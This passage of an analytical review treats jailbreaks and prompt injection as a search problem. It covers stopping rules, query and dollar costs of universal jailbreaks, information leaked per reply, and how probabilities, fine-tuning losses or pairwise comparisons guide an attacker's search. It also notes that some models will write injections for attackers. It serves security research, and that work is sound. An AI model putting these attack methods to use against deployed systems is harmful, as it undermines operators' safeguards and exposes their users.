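$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n}<\frac{c}{V},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\frac{\alpha V}{c}-\alpha-\beta.$$

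With $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=4$ and a success worth 200 attempts ($c/V=0.005$), the right-hand side is 75.6, and the attacker gives up after 76 failures.

This rule compares stopping now with making one more attempt and then stopping. Looking one step ahead is enough here because an attempt either succeeds, which ends the search, or fails, which lowers the estimated chance of success for every later attempt. Once the next attempt has a negative expected value, all later ones do too, so no plan for continuing has a positive expected value. Such problems are called monotone, and the textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that looking one step ahead is optimal for them, with some extra conditions when the search has no fixed end. In many other searches the rule is too short-sighted, because an attempt that loses money on average may reveal something that makes later attempts more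 profitable. The argument therefore depends on failures never raising the estimate. An attacker who can recognise a near miss may see the estimate rise after a failure, and may sensibly pay for attempts just to learn from the replies.

Under the rule, the attacker in the example succeeds in about 71% of cases and gives up on the rest, making 33 attempts per case on average. The successes are worth the cost of 141 attempts per case, so the attack is very profitable. If the attacker also believes that one target in five is completely immune, each failure is stronger evidence that further attempts will fail, and the stopping point falls from 76 attempts to 43.

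### Expected queries to the first success

A natural measure based on this theory is the average number of queries before an attack succeeds. In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) reduced this average to below 17 for a jailbreak after raising the average success rate of their prompts above 40%. If every prompt had a 40% chance of success, the average would be 2.5 queries. The gap is likely due to a few hard requests that take many more queries and raise the average.

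In the Beta model, the expected number of attempts for an attacker who never gives up is infinite whenever $\alpha$ is 1 or less, because nearly immune cases are common enough to make the average diverge. Both fitted values from the previous section, 0.16 and 0.37, are in this range. A finite average therefore requires a cap on attempts, and its value depends on where researchers put the cap and how they count the cases that reach it.

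The common solution is to average over successful attacks only, which leaves out abandoned cases, the ones that take the most attempts. In the worked example, this gives about 15 attempts per success for an attacker who stops after 76 failures. Including the attempts on abandoned cases raises the figure to 47.

### Discounting a success by its steps

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep the usual success rate and report a second figure beside it that takes off points for repeated queries. They argue that each call to the target gives the operator another opportunity to detect the attack and intervene. For request $i$, let $S_i$ be 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if not, $K_i$ the number of calls after the first, and $N$ the largest number allowed. The score is

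$$\max\left\{0,\;S_i-\lambda\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\},$$

and the cost-aware success rate is its average over all requests. Menon and Cheng set the penalty $\lambda$ to 0.2, so a success always scores between 0.8 and 1.

They tested three jailbreak methods on three small open models with 100 forbidden requests. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt over 20 rounds, succeeded on 60% of requests. PAP, which makes a single persuasive rephrasing, succeeded on 60.8%. The discount lowers PAIR's score to 48% and leaves PAP's unchanged. GCG, the gradient method, lost 7 to 8.7 points on the three models.

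The discount is less informative than it looks. PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its score on all three models, as happens when every success is counted as using the full budget, so its score doesn't show how early the successes came. Each method's steps are counted relative to its own limit, so 20 rounds of PAIR incur the same penalty as 250 steps of GCG. GCG needs the model's weights and can run on the attacker's own copy, where no operator is watching. The maximum penalty of 20% was chosen without estimating how likely detection is or how much it would harm the attacker.

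### Pricing a jailbreak in dollars

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), working with the safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of jailbreaking commercial models in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They looked for *universal* jailbreaks, defined as constructions that get harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They assembled 1,000 candidates at random from 67 mostly public techniques, and an experienced red-teamer built 500 more by hand.

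Their simplest figure is the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For random search in July 2026, it was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so they also estimated the cost for someone who works through the candidates in random order and stops at the first that holds up. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and runs the survivors on 103 requests. That is enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. The estimated cost is

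$$\bar c\;\times\;\left[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\right]\;\times\;\frac{M}{\sum_v w_v}\;\times\;\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of a query, and the bracket is the average number of queries per candidate. $\bar s$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the short test. $M$ is the number of candidates and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests, so the third factor is the expected number of candidates before a success.

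The short test is a stopping rule for each candidate. If 5% of candidates pass it, the attacker uses an average of about 13 queries per candidate instead of 103. In the published estimates, the test cuts the cost by a factor of roughly five to eleven. For example, a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons costs $102 instead of $719 on Grok 4.5, and $307 instead of about $3,300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

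The last factor in the formula corrects for near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity $\rho_{uv}$ of two candidates as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that either uses, leaving out techniques common to all candidates. They then compute an effective number of distinct successes,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_{u,v}w_uw_v\,\rho_{uv}},$$

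and $N_{\text{ind}}$ is the same quantity with the similarity between different candidates set to zero. If ten equally good jailbreaks have nothing in common, the correction is 1. If every pair has a similarity of one half, the estimated cost goes up 5.5 times, and if all ten are identical in composition it goes up tenfold.

Timm and colleagues justify this correction by comparing ten variants of one idea to a single, slightly bigger needle in a haystack. This reasoning is doubtful for the attacker they describe, because someone who draws candidates at random from the pool finds a working one just as soon, on average, whether or not the ten resemble each other. The correction makes more sense for measuring how exposed the target is, since one patch might remove all ten variants but not ten unrelated attacks.

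When no candidate succeeds, the formula divides by zero, so Timm and colleagues report a lower bound instead. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the success rate is below about three in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Putting this limit into the formula gives a cost of at least $14,200. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have this bound in all five domains, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have it for biological weapons. The figures are identical because they depend on the size of the test, so they don't show which of these targets is hardest. The bound applies only to searches through this pool of fixed constructions. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adapt to the target's replies. They note that such methods can work where fixed attacks stop improving, but at a much higher cost.

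### What hardening does to the price

The clearest cost figures for prompt injection come from *SecPO*, in which Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B to resist injections. They used training examples containing injections that a search had strengthened over up to 240 attempts, and trained the model towards the answer that the original model gives when the injection is absent. They then attacked the trained model on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, using the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues with up to 800 attempts per case. They also attacked the original model, a version with an earlier defence called Meta-SecAlign, and two commercial models.

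Among successful attacks, the mean number of queries rose from 109 with the earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, to 227 with SecPO, and the mean cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90. These averages cover 63 successes for Meta-SecAlign and seven for SecPO. The last column of the table also counts queries spent on failed searches, assuming each used all 800 attempts.

| Target | ASR@800 | Mean queries, successes only | Mean cost, successes only | Queries per success, failures included |
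|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | 26 | $0.88 | about 210 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 109 | $5.92 | about 320 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 8.8% | 227 | $34.90 | about 8,600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 164 | $8.64 | about 6,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 70 | $2.68 | about 160 |

SecPO appears to have doubled the attacker's work if we use the published averages, but multiplied it by about 26 if we use the full count. The full count overstates the work for an attacker who gives up early on hard cases, as the stopping rule recommends. Counting only the successes understates it, because no attacker knows in advance which seven of the 80 cases will succeed.

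### What the prices leave out

The price and number of queries leave out the risk that the operator notices the attack, but the theory can include it. Weitzman remarked in a footnote that his discount factor could stand for the chance of an accident that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. In the Beta example, suppose that the operator notices each attempt with probability $d$, which ends the search and costs the attacker an amount $L$, for example through a closed account. An attempt then costs $c+dL$ on average, and the attacker should stop once $p_n$ falls below $(c+dL)/V$. With a 2% chance of detection and a loss equal to the price of 50 attempts, the attacker should stop after 36 failures instead of 76. If the attacker loses nothing beyond the chance to continue, the stopping point doesn't change. Detection still protects the target in that case, because the attacker has only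 a 22% chance of making 76 attempts unnoticed.

The dollar estimates also leave out the attacker's labour and skill. In the test by Timm and colleagues, 6.3% of the random candidates were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer assembled. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An expert would need far fewer queries than the estimates are based on, but would spend time that they don't include. Timm and colleagues also assume that the attacker already has their software, and they describe their figures as a relative comparison, not an absolute price.

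Reusing an injection raises $V$. If an injection that works on one assistant would also work on 49 others, and each is worth as much as the first, a success is worth 50 times as much. The attacker in the example should then persist for 3,996 failures. An operator who judges the risk by the value of a single account will underestimate how long such an attacker will search.

Finally, $c$ depends on the models that the attacker uses, and these are getting cheaper. In the search behind the SecPO figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the injections, and successful attacks on the hardened model cost an average of about 15 cents per query. Chen, Peng and colleagues also released a version that uses cheaper models to write and grade the injections. It can make 800 attempts on each of the 80 cases for less than $200 in total, or about 0.3 cents per attempt. They don't give its success rate against SecPO,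 so its attacks may be weaker. In the Beta example, a tenfold fall in $c$ raises the stopping point from 76 failures to 796 and reduces the share of cases that survive from 29% to 12%.

Model developers can make attacks more expensive again if their models refuse to write injections. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models do refuse, but that others will still write them, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the low-cost model that grades the attacks in their cheaper version.

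## Theory: how much a reply can tell the attacker

A blind attacker learns from a failure only that the target is probably harder than it seemed. If replies carry more information, the attacker may succeed in far fewer attempts.

Suppose the attacker has $2^{20}$ candidate texts for the calendar entry, about a million, and exactly one of them works. If each failure rules out only the text just submitted, the attacker needs about 524,000 attempts on average. If the attacker also learns from each reply which half of the remaining candidates contains the working text, 524,288 candidates remain after one reply, 262,144 after two, and only one after 20. Both searches cover the same texts, so the difference in attempts comes entirely from the replies.

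*Re-Search* (2026), a study of a questioning game with a hidden solution, proves that $T$ replies, each with $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible values, supply at most $T\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits of information in total, even if each question depends on earlier answers. Singling out one of $2^{20}$ equally likely candidates takes 20 bits, so an attacker who gets only yes-or-no replies needs at least 20 of them to guarantee finding it. Real replies may supply much less than this maximum. When the attacker tests one text out of a million candidates, the reply "failed" is almost certain in advance, so it hardly narrows the search.

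An attacker who wants a secret that the assistant holds can ask questions that halve the remaining possibilities. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) reports a simulated case in which a secret of $n$ bits took about $n$ yes-or-no questions. An attacker looking for a text that works cannot halve the possibilities this way, because submitting a text tests only that text. Zhang, Ding and colleagues try to get a more informative reply by having the target compare two candidate texts.

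### Mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty as *entropy*. If a hidden property $T$ takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(T)=\sum_t p(t)\log_2\frac{1}{p(t)}.$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among $2^{20}$ equally likely candidates has 20 bits. A yes-or-no event with a 1% chance has only 0.08 bits, because the answer is nearly always no.

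The *mutual information* between a reply $Z$ and the property $T$ is the amount by which seeing the reply reduces this uncertainty on average:

$$I(Z;T)=H(T)-H(T\mid Z).$$

For example, suppose the attacker wants to know whether the calendar assistant can send email, and considers both answers equally likely. A reply that is always right carries 1 bit. A reply that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so carries 0.53. At 75% it carries 0.19 bits, and at 50% it carries none.

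The same kind of test can yield very different amounts of information at different stages of a search. In the search through a million texts, testing a single candidate yields about 0.00002 bits at the start and a full bit when only two candidates remain.

### A proposed minimum number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, applied these ideas to attacks on language models. They treat the attacker as someone trying to infer a hidden property $T$, such as the text of a system prompt. $Z$ is whatever the service shows in response to a query, which may include the model's visible reasoning or the probabilities of its tokens. If each query leaks at most $I$ bits about $T$, they claim that an attacker who will accept a probability of failure $\varepsilon$ needs at least

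$$N\geq\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries, and that a good adaptive attacker can come close to this minimum. With $I=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the formula gives 67 queries. Doubling the leak halves the number.

*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (MBZUAI, 2025), published by their university, suggests a practical use for the formula. If a service leaks $I$ bits per query and allows $N$ queries an hour, then $N\cdot I$ would limit how fast any attacker can progress. An operator who wanted to show the model's reasoning could compensate for the extra leakage by allowing fewer queries.

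### Where the proof goes wrong

The formula fails in a simple case. Let $T$ be a yes-or-no property with even odds, and let each reply reveal it without error. Then $I$ is 1 bit, and one query determines $T$ with certainty. But the formula gives a minimum of seven queries for $\varepsilon=1\%$ and 20 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how well anyone can guess a hidden quantity from partial information. For a yes-or-no property it implies

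$$N\cdot I\;\geq\;H(T)-h(\varepsilon),$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\varepsilon$. The right-hand side can never exceed 1 bit, because a yes-or-no property has no more than 1 bit to reveal. Kaneko and Baldwin note correctly that $h(\varepsilon)$ is smaller than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ and then conclude that $N\cdot I$ must be at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. This doesn't follow. The term $h(\varepsilon)$ enters with a minus sign, so replacing it with something larger only weakens the inequality. The version published at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025 has the same theorem and the same step as the earlier preprint.

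The formula is also wrong when replies are noisy. If each reply is right 90% of the time, an attacker who takes a majority vote of five replies is wrong 0.9% of the time, but the formula gives a minimum of 13 queries.

For a property with $K$ equally likely values, Fano's inequality gives a bound that does hold when every reply carries at most $I$ bits:

$$N\geq\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2K-1}{I}.$$

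Kaneko and Baldwin also derive this bound, but then replace its numerator with $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. When $K$ is large, the replacement is valid but makes the bound much weaker, because the bound no longer depends on the number of possibilities. The table compares the two bounds at a tolerated error of 1%.

| Hidden property | Each reply | Minimum from the disputed formula | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Queries that suffice |
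|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Always right | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes or no | Right 90% of the time | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| One of $2^{20}$ | Halves the field | 7 | 19 | 20 |

The formula's estimate is too high for simple properties and too low for complicated ones. In security, the size of the secret is usually what matters. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022) found the same dependence on size when an attacker tries to reconstruct private training data that could have any of $M$ values. The privacy protection can be loosened in proportion to $\log M$ before the attacker gains much.

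The leak $I$ also needs a careful definition. Kaneko and Baldwin define it from what the attacker knows at the start, but a later query can reveal more than the first, as the test of one text in a million shows. *Daydreaming* (2026), a study of how outsiders can reconstruct an agent's hidden skills, avoids the problem by taking the largest leak over every possible state of the attacker's knowledge and every history. The resulting bound is valid but hard to use, because it requires a proof of how large the leak could ever become. *Daydreaming* therefore does not claim that its bound limits attackers with the 43 or 96 queries it considers.

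A logarithmic law also holds for noisy replies, but with a different denominator. An attacker who keeps asking until the evidence is strong enough (the sequential probability ratio test) needs roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/D$ queries on average. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the replies look when the true answer is yes and when it is no. For replies that are right 90% of the time, $D$ is 2.5 bits and the mutual information $I$ is 0.53 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin treat $D$ and $I$ as nearly the same when they argue that attackers can reach the minimum number of queries, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$. When replies are barely better than chance, $D$ is about four times $I$. An attacker whose replies are right 55% of the time needs about 225 queries on average for an error of 1%, while the formula gives a minimum of over 900. In this range the number of queries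 is still proportional to $1/I$, so the inverse relation still works as a rule of thumb for weak signals.

Kaneko and Baldwin also describe a sharp change between services that leak nothing, where attackers would need about $1/\varepsilon$ queries, and those that leak a little, where they would need about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This seems to confuse the tolerated failure rate with the chance that one query succeeds. Even without a leak, a blind attacker's risk of total failure falls exponentially with the number of queries, so the number needed grows only logarithmically as the tolerated failure rate shrinks. For an event with a chance of 0.001 per query, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of a hit and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The second figure is about 1.5 times the first, whereas growth proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ would make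 it five times as large.

### Inferring a property and finding a text

Even a correct bound on inference would not directly limit an attacker who wants a text that works. For jailbreaks, Kaneko and Baldwin let $T$ be a flag, calculated from the model's reply, that records whether the attack succeeded. An attacker who reads a refusal knows the flag, so the inference error is zero, but they still have no jailbreak. The definition of $\varepsilon$ concerns the chance that the attack fails, while the proof concerns the chance that the attacker guesses $T$ wrongly.

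Two of the three attacks in their study fit the theory better, because the attacker really is trying to recover a fixed hidden text. Getting the calendar assistant to email a stranger is like the jailbreak. To apply information theory there, the hidden quantity has to be *which texts work*. Suppose that the attacker's best text, chosen before seeing any reply, has a chance $p$ of working. To become certain of having a text that works, the attacker then needs at least

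$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

bits from the replies. If only one of the $10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens works and the attacker knows nothing more, this is 332 bits. If $p$ is 2%, the share of distinct contest submissions that achieved their objective in the data of Damianakis and Psounis, it is 5.6 bits. An attacker with good first ideas needs little feedback, and most of the information comes from what they already know about language models.

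### What the experiment supports

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their law on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and open models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families. The attacks tried to extract a hidden system prompt, jailbreak the model, or recover an article that the researchers had made the model "unlearn". The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with *logits* (the scores behind the token probabilities), the answer with the model's visible reasoning, or all three. Two adaptive methods, versions of GCG and PAIR, used the replies to choose the next text. A non-adaptive method only paraphrased the starting prompts. No attack used more than 2,000 queries.

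To estimate the leak, the researchers trained a small network on top of RoBERTa, an older language model, to relate what the attacker saw to whether the attack succeeded. They plotted the number of queries against the leak, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of $-1$ means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries.

Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only answers, about a hundred with logits and a few dozen with the reasoning. Each model's average slope lay between $-0.97$ and $-1.03$ for the adaptive attacks, and between $-0.32$ and $0.26$ for the non-adaptive attack. Making the model's choice of words less random reduced the measured leak and raised the number of queries needed along the same line.

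This is decent evidence that attackers who respond to what they see benefit from seeing more. It doesn't support the theorem, because the slope describes how the number of queries varies with the leak, and the mistake in the proof concerns how it varies with $\varepsilon$ and the number of possibilities.

For jailbreaks, the measured leak is also hard to interpret. The test of success is whether a safety classifier flags the reply, so the reply should determine $T$. If the classifier judges only the answer, logits and reasoning cannot add information about $T$ once the attacker has read the answer. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that these signals add about half a bit. The estimating network may have missed some of the information in the answer. The signals may also have helped the attacker choose the next text, which is a different kind of information from the one in the theorem.

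There are several reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The paper's conclusion gives a median jailbreak budget of "thousands of queries", but attacks were capped at 2,000. The paper also describes a variant of GCG that tests every candidate token at each position, which would hardly fit within that cap. The leak estimates are designed to err on the low side, and MBZUAI calls them conservative. But underestimating the leak is dangerous for an operator who uses the estimates to set a query limit, because a larger leak means a faster attack.

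The advice to keep the leak below one bit per query also gives no protection against jailbreaks. A reply can never carry more than one bit about a yes-or-no property, so every service already meets that standard. *Spore* (2026) states the one-bit limit when it reuses the formula to analyse the extraction of private data.

### Smooth, rugged and flat landscapes

How much a failed attempt helps the attacker depends on how the scores of similar texts compare. Researchers describe this with a *landscape*, in which each text is a location and its score is the height there. The score may be the chance of success or a grader's mark for partial progress.

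Suppose each of the $2^{20}$ candidates combines 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether the entry is formal or casual. On a *smooth* landscape, the score might be the number of correct choices. The attacker can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and reach the highest score in about 20 attempts, as in the halving example.

On a *flat* landscape with one isolated peak, every text scores zero except the one that works. Changing a choice doesn't reveal whether it was right, so the attacker is back to 524,000 attempts. This is a sparse reward, described as a landscape. No search method can help unless the attacker has some outside knowledge of where the peak might be.

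A *rugged* landscape has plenty of variation, but much of it is a poor guide to the best texts. In the extreme case, every text has an independent random score. Each text has 20 neighbours that differ from it in one choice, and a one in 21 chance of scoring higher than all of them. The landscape therefore has about 50,000 local peaks, and an attacker who only accepts improvements will get stuck on one of them. Starting again from different texts or making larger changes helps, but both use up attempts.

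The score the attacker observes may have a different landscape from the real objective. Where the real objective is flat, partial credit from a grader can give the search a direction, but if the grader is unreliable, that direction may lead away from any text that works.

### Measuring ruggedness on ordinary tasks

The clearest measurement of a prompt landscape comes from research on improving prompts, not on attacks. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used three search methods to improve DeepSeek-V3.1's system prompt for translating financial formulas into code, labelling financial terms (the FiNER benchmark), and operating apps as an agent (AppWorld).

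They then converted each prompt into a point in a mathematical space, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the distance between prompts. For pairs of prompts at distance $d$, they computed

$$\gamma(d)=\tfrac12\,\text{average of }(a_i-a_j)^2,$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the accuracies of the two prompts. This *semivariogram*, a tool from geology and mining, starts low if similar prompts perform alike and rises with distance until prompts have nothing more in common. They fitted the curve $c_0+c_1(1-e^{-d/a})$, in which $c_0$ represents noise and $a$ is the *range*. A long range indicates a smooth landscape. Leaving out the noise, the fitted correlation between two prompts is $e^{-d/a}$.

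| Task | Prompts | Range $a$ | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the first two landscapes as rugged and FiNER as smooth. They define the range as the distance at which accuracies become effectively uncorrelated, but the fitted correlation is still 0.37 at that distance and falls to 0.05 only at about three times the range. So even the rugged landscapes have some structure that a search could use. The researchers also found that leaving out 13 very long FiNER prompts, which their embedding model had cut off, changed the range only from 0.66 to 0.64.

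Ruggedness did not predict which search method would score highest. On financial formulas, the method that used agents to diagnose errors scored 86.5%, against 85.5% for the two simpler methods. On AppWorld, which is equally rugged, an evolutionary search scored 79.8% and the agent method 79.2%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of error the model made. But the test sets had 200 and 168 tasks, so the gaps are only about two tasks and one task, respectively, and the methods may have been equally good.

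### Why attacks may have a different landscape

There are good reasons not to apply these ranges to prompt injection. The accuracy of an ordinary prompt is an average over hundreds of questions, so it can rise in small steps. An attacker trying to make one assistant send one email usually sees only success or failure. A text meant to work across many user requests has a more gradual score, but the attacker can measure it only by testing the text on many requests.

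Zhu and colleagues also measured only prompts that had entered the pool of the best two at some point in a search. The fitted standard deviation of accuracy across these prompts was only four to seven percentage points, so the measurement covers only prompts that work fairly well. An attacker has to search among prompts that mostly fail. Developers also train models to resist known injections, which they don't do for good prompts that label financial terms. This training may reduce the differences in success rate among texts similar to the injections that used to work.

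Few measurements of attack objectives exist, and they are narrow. *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models* (2024) plots the scores of a tree search as it refined jailbreak prompts for two tasks. The landscape was mostly flat, and the search reached local maxima in a single step. If that is typical, trying different ideas is a better use of attempts than refining one idea for many rounds. But two tasks are very little evidence, and the plot shows how scores changed during refinement, not how they vary with the distance between texts. A grader that gives few distinct scores could also make a sloping landscape look flat.

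*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) compares ordinary prompts with finished jailbreak prompts produced by GCG, after adding small random disturbances to each. The measured loss was more sensitive to disturbance around the jailbreaks, which suggests that they sit on narrow peaks. Defenders can use this difference to detect such prompts. However, GCG produces unnatural strings of tokens, and a persuasive text by a human writer may sit on a much broader peak. The comparison also doesn't show how an attacker could reach a peak from further away.

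Some papers about jailbreaks use "landscape" to mean something other than how success varies between texts. Biroli's energy landscape describes how a model comes to complete a request. He assumes that it is extremely rugged between safe and unsafe outputs, but does not measure its ruggedness. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies language models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word, and finds that harmful and harmless requests occupy clearly separate regions in the model's first-step output. Neither paper shows whether an attacker who changes a few words can expect a similar result.

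Success rates for repeated attempts offer some indirect evidence that parts of the landscape may slope, since attacks succeeded against most agents in *BrowseSafe++* more often than blind repetition can explain. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by contrast, one success gave little help in finding another. Small changes to spelling or layout may therefore give the attacker almost no guidance, even where changing the text's argument would bring the attacker closer to success.

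## Experiments: which replies guide a search

A search can improve a prompt step by step only if the attacker can tell from the target's replies which changes bring the prompt closer to success. Those replies range from exact probabilities to a bare indication of failure. No study has compared the whole range on the same targets, and more detailed replies have not always guided the search better.

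### Output probabilities

An attacker who can look up probabilities measures how likely the target is to produce an output chosen in advance, such as the calendar assistant's agreement to email the stranger. The usual measure is the *loss*,

$$L(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

where $x$ is the whole input, including the attacker's text, and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the tokens of the chosen output. Suppose the output has ten tokens and the target gives each a 10% chance. The whole output then has a chance of one in ten billion, and thousands of replies would all look like the same failure. If a new wording raises one token's chance to 50%, the output becomes five times as likely. The replies look no different, but the loss falls by 1.6.

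Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, used this signal to attack a text-completion version of GPT-3.5. Their test was stricter than an ordinary jailbreak because the model had to produce a given harmful string word for word, much as some injections need an exact tool call. They succeeded on 86% of 574 strings, spending at most 20 cents on each. A starting text designed for each string was enough for 28% of them before any search, and the search succeeded on about four-fifths of the rest.

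Using the target's own probabilities made a large difference. Against the open model Vicuna 7B, a gradient attack optimised only on the larger Vicuna 13B never succeeded. A search that used Vicuna 13B to shortlist changes, but used the target's probabilities to choose which to keep, succeeded on 38.8% of strings. Gradients mattered less. A version that tried random changes instead of using gradients still outperformed the standard gradient method, GCG, by about 30%, partly because it chose which token to change more efficiently.

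Even this signal helped little when the search had a bad starting point. Hayase and colleagues succeeded on two of the first 20 strings when they began with random tokens.

Filters can reveal the same kind of information. OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful text, returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. By using 2,000 requests to lower the sum of these scores, the researchers found a single 20-token ending that got 99.2% of 554 new strings past the filter. About a third passed without it.

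Probabilities can also guide an attacker model that writes ordinary sentences. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), a language model received 16 attempts ranked by loss and wrote feedback on them. With that feedback, the attacker model became more likely to write the prompts with lower losses.

Few attackers of commercial models still have this access. Around September 2023, OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for text that the user supplies. Hayase and colleagues reconstructed them from other features of the service. OpenAI blocked this method too in March 2024, but a slower and more expensive one still worked in May. Anthropic's Claude service returns only text. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), a jailbreak method, still assumes that the attacker can get probabilities for any continuation, which is realistic mainly for models that attackers run themselves.

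### Losses from a fine-tuning service

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The service reports the loss during training so that customers can follow progress. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) showed that a customer who asks for extremely small changes gets back the loss of a nearly unchanged model. This loss gave them a substitute for the probabilities that Google's Gemini service withheld.

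The reported loss was a noisy stand-in for the true probabilities. With long outputs, it tracked them almost perfectly across ten test questions, but it also contained an unknown term that depended on the input, which is the part an attacker varies. In comparisons of ten small variations of a question with a short answer, the variation with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best few, but not always the best.

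They then searched for prompt injections on 40 cases from PurpleLlama, a benchmark in which a web page, document or piece of code contains a handwritten instruction. The search kept the instruction fixed and varied 20 tokens on either side of it. In a control, they replaced the losses with random numbers and changed nothing else.

| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten injection alone | 27.5% | 42.5% |
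| Search guided by random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search guided by reported losses | 65.3% | 82.0% |

The losses account for a little over half of the improvement on both models. The control made random changes but still used the target's replies to choose its final text. After each of its 45 rounds, the program sent the current text to the target 20 times and had a judge score the replies, and at the end it kept the text with the best score. This was enough to gain 16 to 19 points. Some of that gain may be luck, since the best of 45 noisy scores tends to exceed the text's true success rate.

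The loss-guided search nearly lost its advantage when the texts found for Gemini 1.5 Flash were reused against the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its texts succeeded 89.0% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the control. This would make sense if almost any extra tokens help, because a precise signal could then add little.

Labunets and colleagues count 90 queries per case and contrast this with a test by Google's own team, which used 15 million queries and succeeded at most 9% of the time. But each of the 90 fine-tuning calls scored 1,000 candidates, so the search used about 90,000 losses per case. Google's team was also looking for texts that work across many cases, which is harder. Labunets and colleagues' attack cost almost nothing because fine-tuning was free, but it took about 15 hours per case on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

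Anyone who signed up as a developer had this access. The researchers told Google in November 2024, and in early April 2025 Google set a minimum learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. It also required at least four examples per batch, so customers can no longer match a loss to a single example. OpenAI began enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, before the researchers reported anything to it.

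### Asking the target to compare

Zhang and colleagues' method asks the target which of two texts is closer to the goal, so it needs only ordinary replies. They first tried asking for a confidence score from 1 to 100, but the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which they tested on images, almost always answered 0, 5 or 95. These scores were too coarse to show a small improvement.

Comparisons worked better, and the researchers could check them against the model's true probabilities. The model wrongly preferred the worse input only when the two were nearly equal. It rejected real improvements more often, but this only slows the search, because the attacker keeps the current text and tries another change.

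For prompt injection, they used 56 cases adapted from AgentDojo.

| Target | Before the search | Guided by probabilities | Guided by comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | not available | 62.5% |

On the two GPT models, the signals differed by about one case. In jailbreaks of GPT-4.1 mini, comparisons did better than probabilities, with 98% against 56%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that pushing the model towards an agreeable opening triggers its defences, while a request to compare two prompts looks harmless. The average number of queries ranged from 5 to 450 across injections, jailbreaks and altered images.

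The injection experiment has no control that accepts changes at random. Given how much random changes achieved against Gemini, some of the gain probably came from trying many endings rather than from the comparisons.

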